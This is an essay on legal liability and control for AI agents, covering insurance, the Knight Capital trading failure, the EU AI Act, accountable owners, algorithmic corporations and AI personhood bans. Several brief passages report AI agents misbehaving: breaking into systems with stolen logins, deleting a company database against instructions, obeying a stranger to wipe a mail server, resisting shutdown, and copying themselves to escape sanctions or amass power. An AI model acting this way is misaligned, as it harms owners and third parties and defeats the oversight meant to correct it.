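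Owners of AI agents might respond more strongly to insurance terms than drivers do. Shavell suggests that liability may have little effect on driving because drivers already fear injury or prosecution. An agent's mistakes don't physically endanger its owner, so money may be a larger part of the owner's reason to be careful. An insurer could also receive an automatic report whenever an owner raised a spending limit, which would let it monitor some precautions more closely than it can monitor a driver's habits.

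Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that certain corporate crimes are more common at firms that judge employees mainly on short-term profits. A company can respond to liability by changing what it rewards. A model's developer can similarly change what training rewards, but most owners can only change their instructions to the agent, which it may not follow.

Liability also costs money to enforce. Shavell cites estimates that American lawsuits cost a dollar or more in lawyers' fees, time and court expenses for every dollar victims receive. That may be worth paying if the threat of a lawsuit prevents enough accidents. But the owner with $100,000 runs the advertising agent without supervision whether or not victims can sue, so the threat prevents no accidents in this case. A lawsuit would only compensate victims for a tenth of their loss.

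None of these studies is about AI agents, and most of them measure the combined effect of people taking more care and people doing less of the risky activity. Fewer deaths after a dram-shop law could mean that bars refuse drunk customers, or that some bars close earlier. An owner who can't supervise an agent effectively can respond only in the second way, by using agents less. A study of agent owners would therefore need to count the agents people stopped running or never started, as well as the accidents the remaining ones caused.

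## Can rules require that someone really be in control?

Liability leaves owners free to supervise their agents badly and pay for the results. A regulator could instead require the named owner to have real control before the agent runs, or lawmakers could put the liability on whoever already has that control. American securities regulators tried the first approach with automated trading and documented one firm's failure in unusual detail.

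### The market access rule

Investors generally have to trade on a stock exchange through a broker, and their orders carry the broker's identifier. Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under that identifier without any checks, so the exchange could trace each of those orders to a broker that had never seen it.

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to stop this. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates.

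The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to the customer. The only exception is that it can assign specific regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the ultimate investor better. Even then, the first broker stays responsible. At least once a year the broker must review how well its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

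The rule applies to the firm that sends the order to the market, whoever started the trade. The closest equivalent for AI agents would be a duty on the bank, card issuer or wallet company that carries out the payments. Ines's card issuer would have to refuse any payment above a limit, whether or not she had set one herself.

### How Knight Capital lost control

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012, it was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on that function.

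The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's request had been filled. But in 2005 Knight moved the part of the program that counted the shares and never retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after customers' requests had been filled.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what followed. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

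Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Hardly anyone read them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw large positions building at the opening, but the monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit. At the average rate that morning, the faulty server would have reached it in about a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

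Technology staff then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million. The SEC (2013) called the case the first enforcement action under the market access rule.

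Anyone could have traced these trades to Knight, which owned the program, employed the people who maintained it and had a legal duty to control it. Knight still lost control of the program, even though the risk of losing money gave it a much stronger reason to be careful than the threat of a fine. Its losses were nearly 40 times the penalty.

Knight's compliance reviews hadn't revealed the danger. The compliance department had listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, and that the chief executive and the eight senior employees whose statements supported the certificate believed the controls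 did comply.

Knight broke the rule, so its failure is stronger evidence against self-certification than against the rule. If Knight had connected its limits to its order system, as the rule required, it would have lost far less. Nobody knows how many other faulty programs such limits have stopped. But firms have continued to have trouble complying. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which lists problems that the brokerage industry's self-regulator has found in its examinations, describes firms that relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, and others that let a trading venue set their limits.

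Knight would have learned more from a realistic test than from the certificate. Staff could have fed the program a runaway series of orders in a closed environment and checked whether anything cut it off. Such tests also need care. After a weekend recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks kept using the test data when the market reopened and lost nearly $7.5 million.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

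The EU AI Act is the most developed attempt to require human control of AI by law. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. Suppose a supermarket chain uses an agent to shortlist applicants. The current text of *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires the company that built the agent to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, monitor it, override its decisions, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar. The design must also enable them to stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

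The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

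Together, these duties largely match the four powers of control. However, neither article requires anyone to test whether the overseers can stop the agent in time. Another part of the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but it doesn't specifically require them to test the stop function. A supermarket could give a trained manager full authority and a working stop button, and only discover in an emergency that the manager needs an hour to recognise a problem.

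These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. In general, a system in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, unless replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

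The Act's oversight duties wouldn't apply to most of the agents covered here anyway. Shopping isn't on the high-risk list, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal purposes, so Ines would have no oversight duties.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found no other formal framework specifically for agentic AI at the time. Singapore's framework advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, decide in advance which actions need human approval, and test agents before deployment. But it is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to have a working way to stop an agent. An approval step also doesn't let a person control what the agent does between approvals.

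The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly issues voluntary guidance, has been working on how organisations can identify AI agents and manage their permissions. Its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on this in February 2026. Good permission systems make it easier to stop an agent by cutting off its access, but they don't ensure that anybody is watching the agent or knows when to stop it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) write that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it.

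### An accountable owner for every agent

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues make a more demanding proposal in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They want each agent's identity linked to a "named, operationally accountable owner" who oversees how the agent is set up and how it behaves. The report makes no policy recommendations, so this is advice to organisations rather than a proposed law. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly calls for every AI identity to have a human owner who is accountable in substance as well as form.

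A company could meet the wording of such a rule by typing a name into a register. Reid and colleagues recommend other controls that would make this harder. Reviewers would have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access to tools and undo actions that haven't taken effect. The organisation would also set a maximum workload for each reviewer.

Suppose a hotel chain names Priya as the owner of 60 purchasing agents, each of which sends her 20 requests for approval a day. At 30 seconds each, the 1,200 requests would take her ten hours. If she can review carefully for five hours a day, she can handle 30 agents. The chain would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find a second reviewer.

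Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known failures among the real requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. The hotel might slip 20 bad purchases into Priya's queue. If she catches 18 when she has plenty of time but only seven on a normal day, she knows what to look for and has too much to do. If she catches seven either way, a lighter workload won't help. Her catch rate is much better evidence of control than her name or signature, but it only shows whether she notices bad purchases. The hotel would also have to rehearse stopping the agents.

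If Priya had the title but no authority to pause anything, she would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that somebody else designed. A law that required a named owner could make this more common, because every company would have to name someone.

| Rule or guidance | Who has to follow it | Does it include a power to stop? | Does anyone have to test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
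| Market access rule | US brokers | Yes, automatic limits that block orders | Brokers must review their controls every year |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Neither article requires a test of the stop |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Not as a requirement | Not as a requirement |
| NIST's identity work | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Only by withdrawing access | Not as a requirement |
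| Reid and colleagues | Nobody, as it is advice | Yes, for human reviewers | It recommends planted failures, which test noticing |

The advice works best where one organisation governs every agent involved. When the hotel's agents deal with a supplier's agents, Priya can stop only the hotel's. The organisation also has to know which agents it has. Blycha and colleagues believe agentic AI is in use without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. An agent that an employee installed without telling anyone is not in the register and has no reviewer to test.

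### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The law can put liability on someone who already controls the agent, instead of trying to give control to a named owner. The main economic argument for this comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the party who could avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Economists call this party the least-cost avoider.

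Suppose a shopping agent with 100,000 users sometimes signs people up for subscriptions by mistake, which costs each user an average of $10 a year. A user could prevent this by checking every order for hidden subscriptions, but that would take $30 worth of time, so it isn't worth doing. The developer could fix the fault for $200,000 a year, or $2 per user. If users bear the losses, they accept $1 million a year in unwanted subscriptions, but a developer that had to pay for those losses would fix the fault.

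In principle, users who bear the losses could pay the developer to make the repair. But 100,000 strangers would struggle to organise this, and most of them don't know where the fault is.

The developer isn't always the least-cost avoider. MJ Rathbun's operator could easily have switched the agent off after it attacked Scott Shambaugh, whereas the model's developers might not have known about the attack. In the PocketOS case, the easiest precaution was probably for Railway to extend its 48-hour deletion delay to requests from software.

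*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a harder example, in which an agent deleted its owner's whole mail server because someone else asked it to. Responsibility could fall on the owner, who hadn't set up access controls, the person who made the request, or the developer, whose design allowed the agent to obey. Who should pay depends on what each precaution would have cost. If the developer could have spent a few cents per user to make its agents check who was giving an order, it should pay even though the owner could also have prevented the loss.

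Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop favoured deciding these questions in advance, so that each company knows which stage of an agent's lifecycle it is responsible for. They expected that platforms would restrict what agents can do and require strict identification if the platforms were liable, and that customers would be slower to adopt agents if they were liable instead.

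Another argument for developer liability doesn't depend on preventing harm. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) applies this reasoning to most companies that train and deploy AI. It also explains why the law has to settle who pays for the AI's share of the blame, which is 15% in one of its calculations. If the damages were $100,000, the victim would go without $15,000 unless some person or company paid it.

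Developers often control the evidence as well. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better when nobody can reconstruct what happened between a user and an agent, but adds that missing evidence isn't neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. If Ines can't prove what she typed on Monday because the company behind her app deleted the log, a court shouldn't treat the missing evidence as her failure.

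### The EU's new product liability rules

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the technology makes them too hard to prove. Blycha and colleagues note that courts assessing a defect also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

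Under the directive, a manufacturer stays liable for as long as it controls the product. The maker of a kettle can usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A software company can't use that defence if the defect comes from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that can change every copy of an agent therefore remains responsible for the agent's safety.

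The directive does little for people whose agents lose money. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. If a defective agent wiped Ines's family photographs, she might recover the cost of restoring them. She couldn't claim for the leather boots, and a business like PocketOS couldn't claim for its lost bookings.

### American proposals

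The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build, as Stanciuc reports. Existing American law doesn't clearly do this, and members of Congress have drafted several bills that would:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.
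- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make them liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The company whose systems an agent broke into would be a third party, but Ines probably wouldn't, because she is the user.

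A court may rule on some of these questions sooner. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI both built and ran the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so that part of the case won't show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a separate owner.

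### Uses that the developer did not foresee

Developers object that they can't predict everything people will do with a general-purpose model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) agrees that agents' unpredictability may make negligence hard to prove against a developer. A developer could also blame the harm on a user who "jailbroke" the model (defeated its safeguards), but it would have to show who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and perhaps also that its safeguards were good enough. The paper rightly questions companies that confidently forecast their products' benefits but claim they can't forecast the harm.

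*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a compromise based on fault. It would excuse a developer if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the AI's behaviour and no flaw in the safety design had enabled it. But it would treat the developer as knowing about any danger recorded in the AI's logs or internal risk assessments. This is fair to a developer that has looked hard for dangers and found none. But it could also discourage developers from looking, for the same reason that strict liability can discourage a company from keeping logs.

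The least-cost-avoider argument doesn't require a developer to foresee each accident. A car company can't predict which driver will brake late on a wet road, but it knows roughly how often this happens and can decide whether better brakes are worth the cost. Similarly, a developer with millions of users can learn how often its agents misread instructions, while Ines sees only her own orders.

The objection is stronger when the owner determines how much harm is possible. If an investment fund gives an agent $500 million and no trading limit, the developer may know how often the model makes mistakes, but not that one of them could cost $500 million. Making the developer pay for the whole loss would raise the agent's price for people who only use it to buy groceries, and would give the fund little reason to set a limit. A court should reduce what the developer owes when the owner skipped an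 easy precaution. The fund would then bear much of its own loss, and the developer would still pay for faults that no owner could have fixed.

Blycha and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that deploy agents. They argue that strict liability would discourage those companies from using agents at all, unless they had a practical way to manage their liability and insure against it.

### Models that nobody can recall

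A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user. It gives up these powers when it releases the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. If someone removes the safeguards from their copy, the developer can't see the change or switch the copy off.

European law already recognises this difference in one area. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act ban AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, including systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble, providers that keep effective control, for instance through a web interface, could be expected to follow up misuse. What providers must do to correct a problem depends partly on how they released the system, for example as open source. The Product Liability Directive also exempts free, open-source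 software developed outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells is still liable for the product.

A developer has full control over whether to release a model's weights. Making the developer liable for later harm would therefore affect that decision, even though it couldn't affect how people use the model afterwards. Some dangerous models might stay private, but so might some useful ones. For example, Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate the attack on its systems because the commercial models refused to help. Liability would also have little effect on a judgment-proof developer.

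After the release, whoever runs a copy controls it. That is often an identifiable business, and the duties on owners and deployers can apply to it. But Leibo and colleagues consider the hardest cases to be those in which nobody can identify a human owner. The only parties left who might control the agent are then the companies it depends on, such as the one that rents it a server. A hosting company can end the agent's process without understanding what the agent does, so a law could require the company to act promptly after a credible warning. This would work only while the agent stayed where the company could reach it. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a datacentre.

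## Could the agent itself be made to answer?

Liability and oversight rules put pressure on people and companies, such as the agent's owner, its developer or the firm that hosts it. Sometimes none of them could have foreseen what the agent would do, or prevented it at a reasonable cost. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to act on the agent as well, by taking away money it needs or by giving it legal duties of its own. Many American lawmakers want to rule this out, partly because they expect companies to blame their software.

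### Why naming the owner may not be enough

Arbel and colleagues accept that the law needs "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human. Without it, nobody could punish a person who sends an agent to commit fraud. But they argue that even an honest, careful owner often can't predict what an agent will do, because its goals come from its training data, the rewards it received in training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. They compare training an agent to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which it may think the bedroom is allowed. Watching every step would help, but it could cost more than the agent is worth.

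Arbel and colleagues then imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Suing Walmart makes sense if a manager encouraged him or ignored warnings. But it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knows what he is planning and can prevent it simply by not doing it. An agent can also easily refrain from a harmful step, whereas its owner would first have to find out about it. They conclude that sanctions should reach the agent too.

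To make an AI agent itself answer for what it does, the law needs "thick" identity, which picks out the agent as a lasting unit with its own goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess and give her own savings to Betty, so the law has to punish both.

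Sanctions work only if the law treats systems that share goals as one agent and systems with different goals as separate agents. This is hard with AI because seventeen copies of a model might share one set of goals or each have its own, and two copies that behave alike may be pursuing different goals.

### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Unlike Bayern's memberless company, it would always have human owners and would have to disclose who they were.

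An A-corp could act only through a digital certificate. The owner would give the master key to an AI manager, which could issue weaker keys to other AIs. One key might let an AI read network settings but not change them, while another might allow purchases of up to $100. A bank or shop would check the key against a national register in a fraction of a second. If the key covered the transaction, the transaction would bind the A-corp. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about its AIs, because the law would recognise only the A-corp.

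By default, an A-corp's owners could lose only what they had invested. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they ordered the wrongdoing, carelessly created a harmful system, mixed the A-corp's money with their own or left it with too little money. Arbel and colleagues would consider full liability for owners if experience showed it was necessary.

They expect that registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A shop can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian has no such choice about the AI-driven car that hits her. Some buyers and sellers also prefer to stay anonymous. The law would therefore have to require registration and make businesses check for it, perhaps by holding a business that didn't check jointly liable for any harm the agent causes.

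### Why its AIs might share the same goals

Arbel and colleagues expect AIs to group themselves by shared goals, without anyone having to inspect them, because the A-corp would hold the resources every agent needs, above all computing power. An AI with the master key would therefore have a strong reason to share full control only with AIs that had the same goals, since any other might spend those resources on something else.

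In their example, one copy of Claude has the key and instructions to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, instructed to book a flight to Copenhagen, offers to help. The first copy might let the second research cars to the airport, and give it more authority only if it proved reliable.

Managers would sometimes misjudge their helpers. Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to deal with this. An A-corp whose AIs fought over its money would soon run out of it and be unable to buy computing power, so most surviving A-corps would be ones whose AIs worked towards the same ends.

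The incentive argument is plausible, because human founders choose partners and limit junior staff for the same reasons. Selection is a weaker safeguard for outsiders, because it removes A-corps for running out of money rather than for doing harm. An A-corp can be well organised and still quietly cheat its customers, and it will prosper if nobody sues. If it does collapse, its victims may be left without compensation.

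### What a damages award would change

Suppose an A-corp translates instruction manuals. It has $40,000 and spends $2,000 a month on computing. For another $600 a month, it could double-check the safety warnings, which would remove a 5% monthly chance of an error that does $20,000 of damage to a customer's equipment. The AI manager estimates that only one in ten such customers would collect damages, so it skips the check because these errors would cost the A-corp an average of only $100 a month.

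In June, a customer follows a mistranslated warning and burns out a machine. A court orders the A-corp to pay the full $20,000, which would have bought ten months of computing. The manager now expects to pay for every such error. Skipping the check would cost 5% of $20,000, or $1,000 a month, so it starts paying $600 for the check.

The court didn't need to know how many AIs had worked on the manual or what their goals were. The owner, who may not speak either language, didn't have to supervise the translation.

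### Would agents care about the loss?

The award worked because the manager had a use for next year's money. An agent told to translate one manual by Friday has no such use, because a lawsuit can take years and the agent will have finished its task by then. Arbel and colleagues' argument therefore suits agents with long-running tasks, such as keeping a warehouse stocked. A long-lived manager could still have a reason to supervise short-lived helpers, since their mistakes would cost the A-corp money. But the manager would then have the same problem the owner had, which is checking work it didn't do. It could read much faster than a person, though METR's AI analysts also read fast and still missed important things.

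An agent must also respond to the threat of losing money. Arbel and colleagues point out that even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins, and that agents already change their methods when a tool is slow or expensive. They have also built an online simulation where language models face changing legal penalties. This is reasonable evidence that models respond to delays, expenses and penalties they know about. A lawsuit is harder to take into account because it is uncertain and months away, and the agent has to realise that its current work could lead to one. Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database while writing that it was in a simulation. An agent that acted on that assumption would have no reason to expect to pay damages.

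A better test would give agents real budgets for several months, make some of them pay for harm they cause, and compare how they worked afterwards. Until someone does this, the claim that liability would deter A-corps rests largely on an analogy with human companies. The analogy is imperfect because human managers can also go to prison or lose their careers.

### Copies and fresh starts

A sanction achieves little if the agent can start again elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues reply that a copy would start with no money. The original could give it some, but would then have less. If a model secretly copied its weights to another server, the weights would be like "DNA in a test tube" until someone supplied the computing power to run them. Most sellers would rather deal with an A-corp, which they could sue if it didn't pay.

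This assumes that computing power is hard to get without a legal identity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen logins and took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An agent with a self-held crypto wallet can also buy services over x402 without giving a name. Compulsory registration would make this harder only if most hosting companies enforced it.

Copies also make it less clear who suffers a loss. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models that resisted did so more often when told the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat the survival of other copies as partly their own. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can handle such models as long as the copies are in the same A-corp. But copies of a popular model would run thousands of A-corps. If they all shared one goal, bankrupting one A-corp might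 deter the model no more than punishing Anna would deter twins who are happy when either succeeds.

Leibo and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call the missing ingredient "identity friction". People can't easily change their bodies or their relationships, so penalties tend to follow them. An agent that has lost its right to trade can copy itself and get new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which shuts down to escape its debts and reappears under a new name. They suggest several ways to recreate the friction:

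- An agent would have to put up money when it registered, and would lose it for breaking the rules.
- A permanent record would show which agent had created which, so a new agent could inherit its creator's reputation or start on probation.
- An existing agent or organisation would have to supervise each newcomer, and would face a lesser penalty if it did harm.
- Companies that run AI models would check a list of sanctioned agents before serving anyone.

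The deposit is the most robust of these, because it works even if nobody recognises the returning agent. Suppose an agent can make $3,000 by cheating customers before it loses its registration. If registering is free, it can register again and repeat this indefinitely. If it forfeits a $5,000 deposit each time, it loses $2,000 per attempt. The other methods depend on recognising the agent or controlling its access to a model, and an agent that runs an open model on its own server may escape both. But like a large bond, a deposit big enough to deter a million-dollar fraud would exclude most ordinary users.

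### Is the human owner more than a name?

Like any other agent, an A-corp could have a straw owner. Tomas, who sold his login for €300, could just as easily sell his signature on a registration form. Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people may routinely sell their credentials to wealthy AIs. A straw owner would do less damage here than elsewhere if the A-corp had its own money, because victims could collect from it without finding whoever paid Tomas, though they could get no more than it had.

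A genuine owner can weaken the scheme too. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner might take all of an A-corp's assets as dividends. Suppose the owner of the translation business withdraws $15,000 of the $20,000 left after the lawsuit. The A-corp can then lose only $5,000, so skipping the check costs it 5% of that, or $250 a month. Because the check costs $600, the manager cancels it. The A-corp is now judgment-proof, even though its owner is real and easy to find.

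Ownership and deterrence therefore conflict. The more freely the owner can empty the account, the less reason the AIs have to protect what is in it, but an owner who can't touch the money is closer to being an owner in name only. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals, though few owners would knowingly pay for goals they didn't share.

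A compulsory reserve seems more practical. If the translation business had to keep at least $15,000, skipping the check would cost it $750 a month, so the manager would keep paying for the check. After a claim, the A-corp would have to refill the reserve before it could trade again, which would give the AIs a reason to protect money they couldn't spend.

### Feelings, betrayal and power

Arbel and colleagues answer three general objections to their proposal. One is that it treats AIs like people, although penalties work on people because they feel fear and pain. They reply that, for penalties to work, an agent only has to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. This reply succeeds, because a chess program protects its queen without being afraid of losing it. How reliably agents would respond to a lawsuit is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether they feel anything.

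Another objection is that an AI might behave well for years while building up resources, then suddenly use them to do harm. A-corps could make this easier by letting AIs control property. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could see and seize that property. A lawful way to gain resources would also make crime less attractive, and other A-corps would have reason to stop any A-corp that threatened the order they profited from.

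This should help deter an agent considering ordinary fraud. It fails if the agent expects to gain so much that losing its whole balance wouldn't matter, or to become so powerful that no court could collect. Other A-corps might not resist such an agent, especially if they ran on the same model. Arbel and colleagues don't claim that A-corps alone can solve this problem.

The last objection is that successful A-corps would gradually take over the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies instead. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds, and that voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries. The comparison is fair, but they assume that governments could still tax and restrict companies that owned much of the economy. If the objection is right, humans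 may have too little power by then to do so.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when the owner orders it or would profit from it. Under their proposal, the law would place duties on agents without giving them any rights, so an agent would be a "legal actor" but not a legal person.

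They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when doing so is advantageous. A drug smuggler similarly keeps to the speed limit because he doesn't want the police to find his cargo. The AIs in an A-corp might reason the same way, since Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to generally obey the law even if none of their AIs cares about it. If only half of the translation customers could trace an error to the A-corp, skipping the check would cost it $500 a month, and the manager would skip it. An agent designed to respect a legal duty of care should still do the check.

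The proposal has a precedent in the law on human agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the idea, explains that this law developed assuming that agents have their own duty to obey the law. A bookkeeper may refuse to falsify accounts because she too could go to prison, but her employer can remove that obstacle by replacing her with a henchman.

O'Keefe and colleagues are most concerned about governments, because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in such high-stakes settings should first have to show that it follows the law. They don't demand perfect obedience to every law and would let agents take some legal risks. They are unsure when it is justified to require this proof before deployment in other settings.

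Developers can't yet guarantee this kind of obedience. PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database despite instructions not to run destructive commands. The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when humans take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A diner who books two restaurants and cancels one does little damage, but a million agents doing so every evening could leave restaurants half empty. The paper suggests designing AIs to accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, not just to avoid penalties, so that they also follow its spirit.

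A law-following agent could still ignore its owner's wishes, since buying Ines leather boots is legal. When such an agent does break the law, somebody else has to compensate the victim.

### Keeping agents as tools

Many American lawmakers want to prevent AI from ever becoming a legal person. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that Idaho passed the country's first law against AI personhood in 2022. North Dakota and Utah followed. By June 2026, at least nine states had introduced or enacted such laws, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports, and Oklahoma's House had passed its bill by 94 votes to 2.

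Some supporters of banning AI personhood want to protect the special status of humans, while others worry about liability. Maynard wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto the AI. Evans (2025) explains in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* that the Ohio bill would in effect outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a defence.

Lawmakers have good reason to worry about A-corps, because limited liability would let a business use a thinly funded A-corp to avoid liability, as it can with an ordinary company. Making owners fully liable would solve this. It would also make them less willing to register voluntarily, but that would matter less once registration was compulsory. Lawmakers can also protect victims without banning AI personhood. California's AB 316, for example, already stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, without deciding whether an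 AI can be a person.

The tool view works worst when no human can be held responsible. Leibo and colleagues consider requiring every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor, but conclude that this isn't enough, because the sponsor may die, hide behind anonymous companies, or argue that they couldn't foresee what the agent did. In such cases, Leibo and colleagues would let courts act against the agent itself. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could have "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that it could lose its money or its right to trade without ever gaining a vote.

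The state laws don't divide personhood in this way. *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, weather, plants or bodies of water. Missouri's *HB 2286* would do the same. A court in Utah might still accept an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person and the AIs would only run it. Ohio's bill could be a bigger obstacle. BeInCrypto reports that it would prevent AI from owning property or directly managing human employees. An A-corp could hold property in its own name, but its AIs might not be able to supervise any people it hired.

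The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for having no expiry date or procedure for reviewing them as the science changes. It suggests a ten-year limit, which would keep the ban in place for now but require lawmakers to reconsider it. That would also give them time to see whether agents respond to losing money.

Even if the law banned AI personhood, a judge might still be able to order a wallet company to freeze an ownerless agent's money, or a hosting company to shut the agent down. But the victims would need a rule that let them claim the frozen money when there was no owner to sue.
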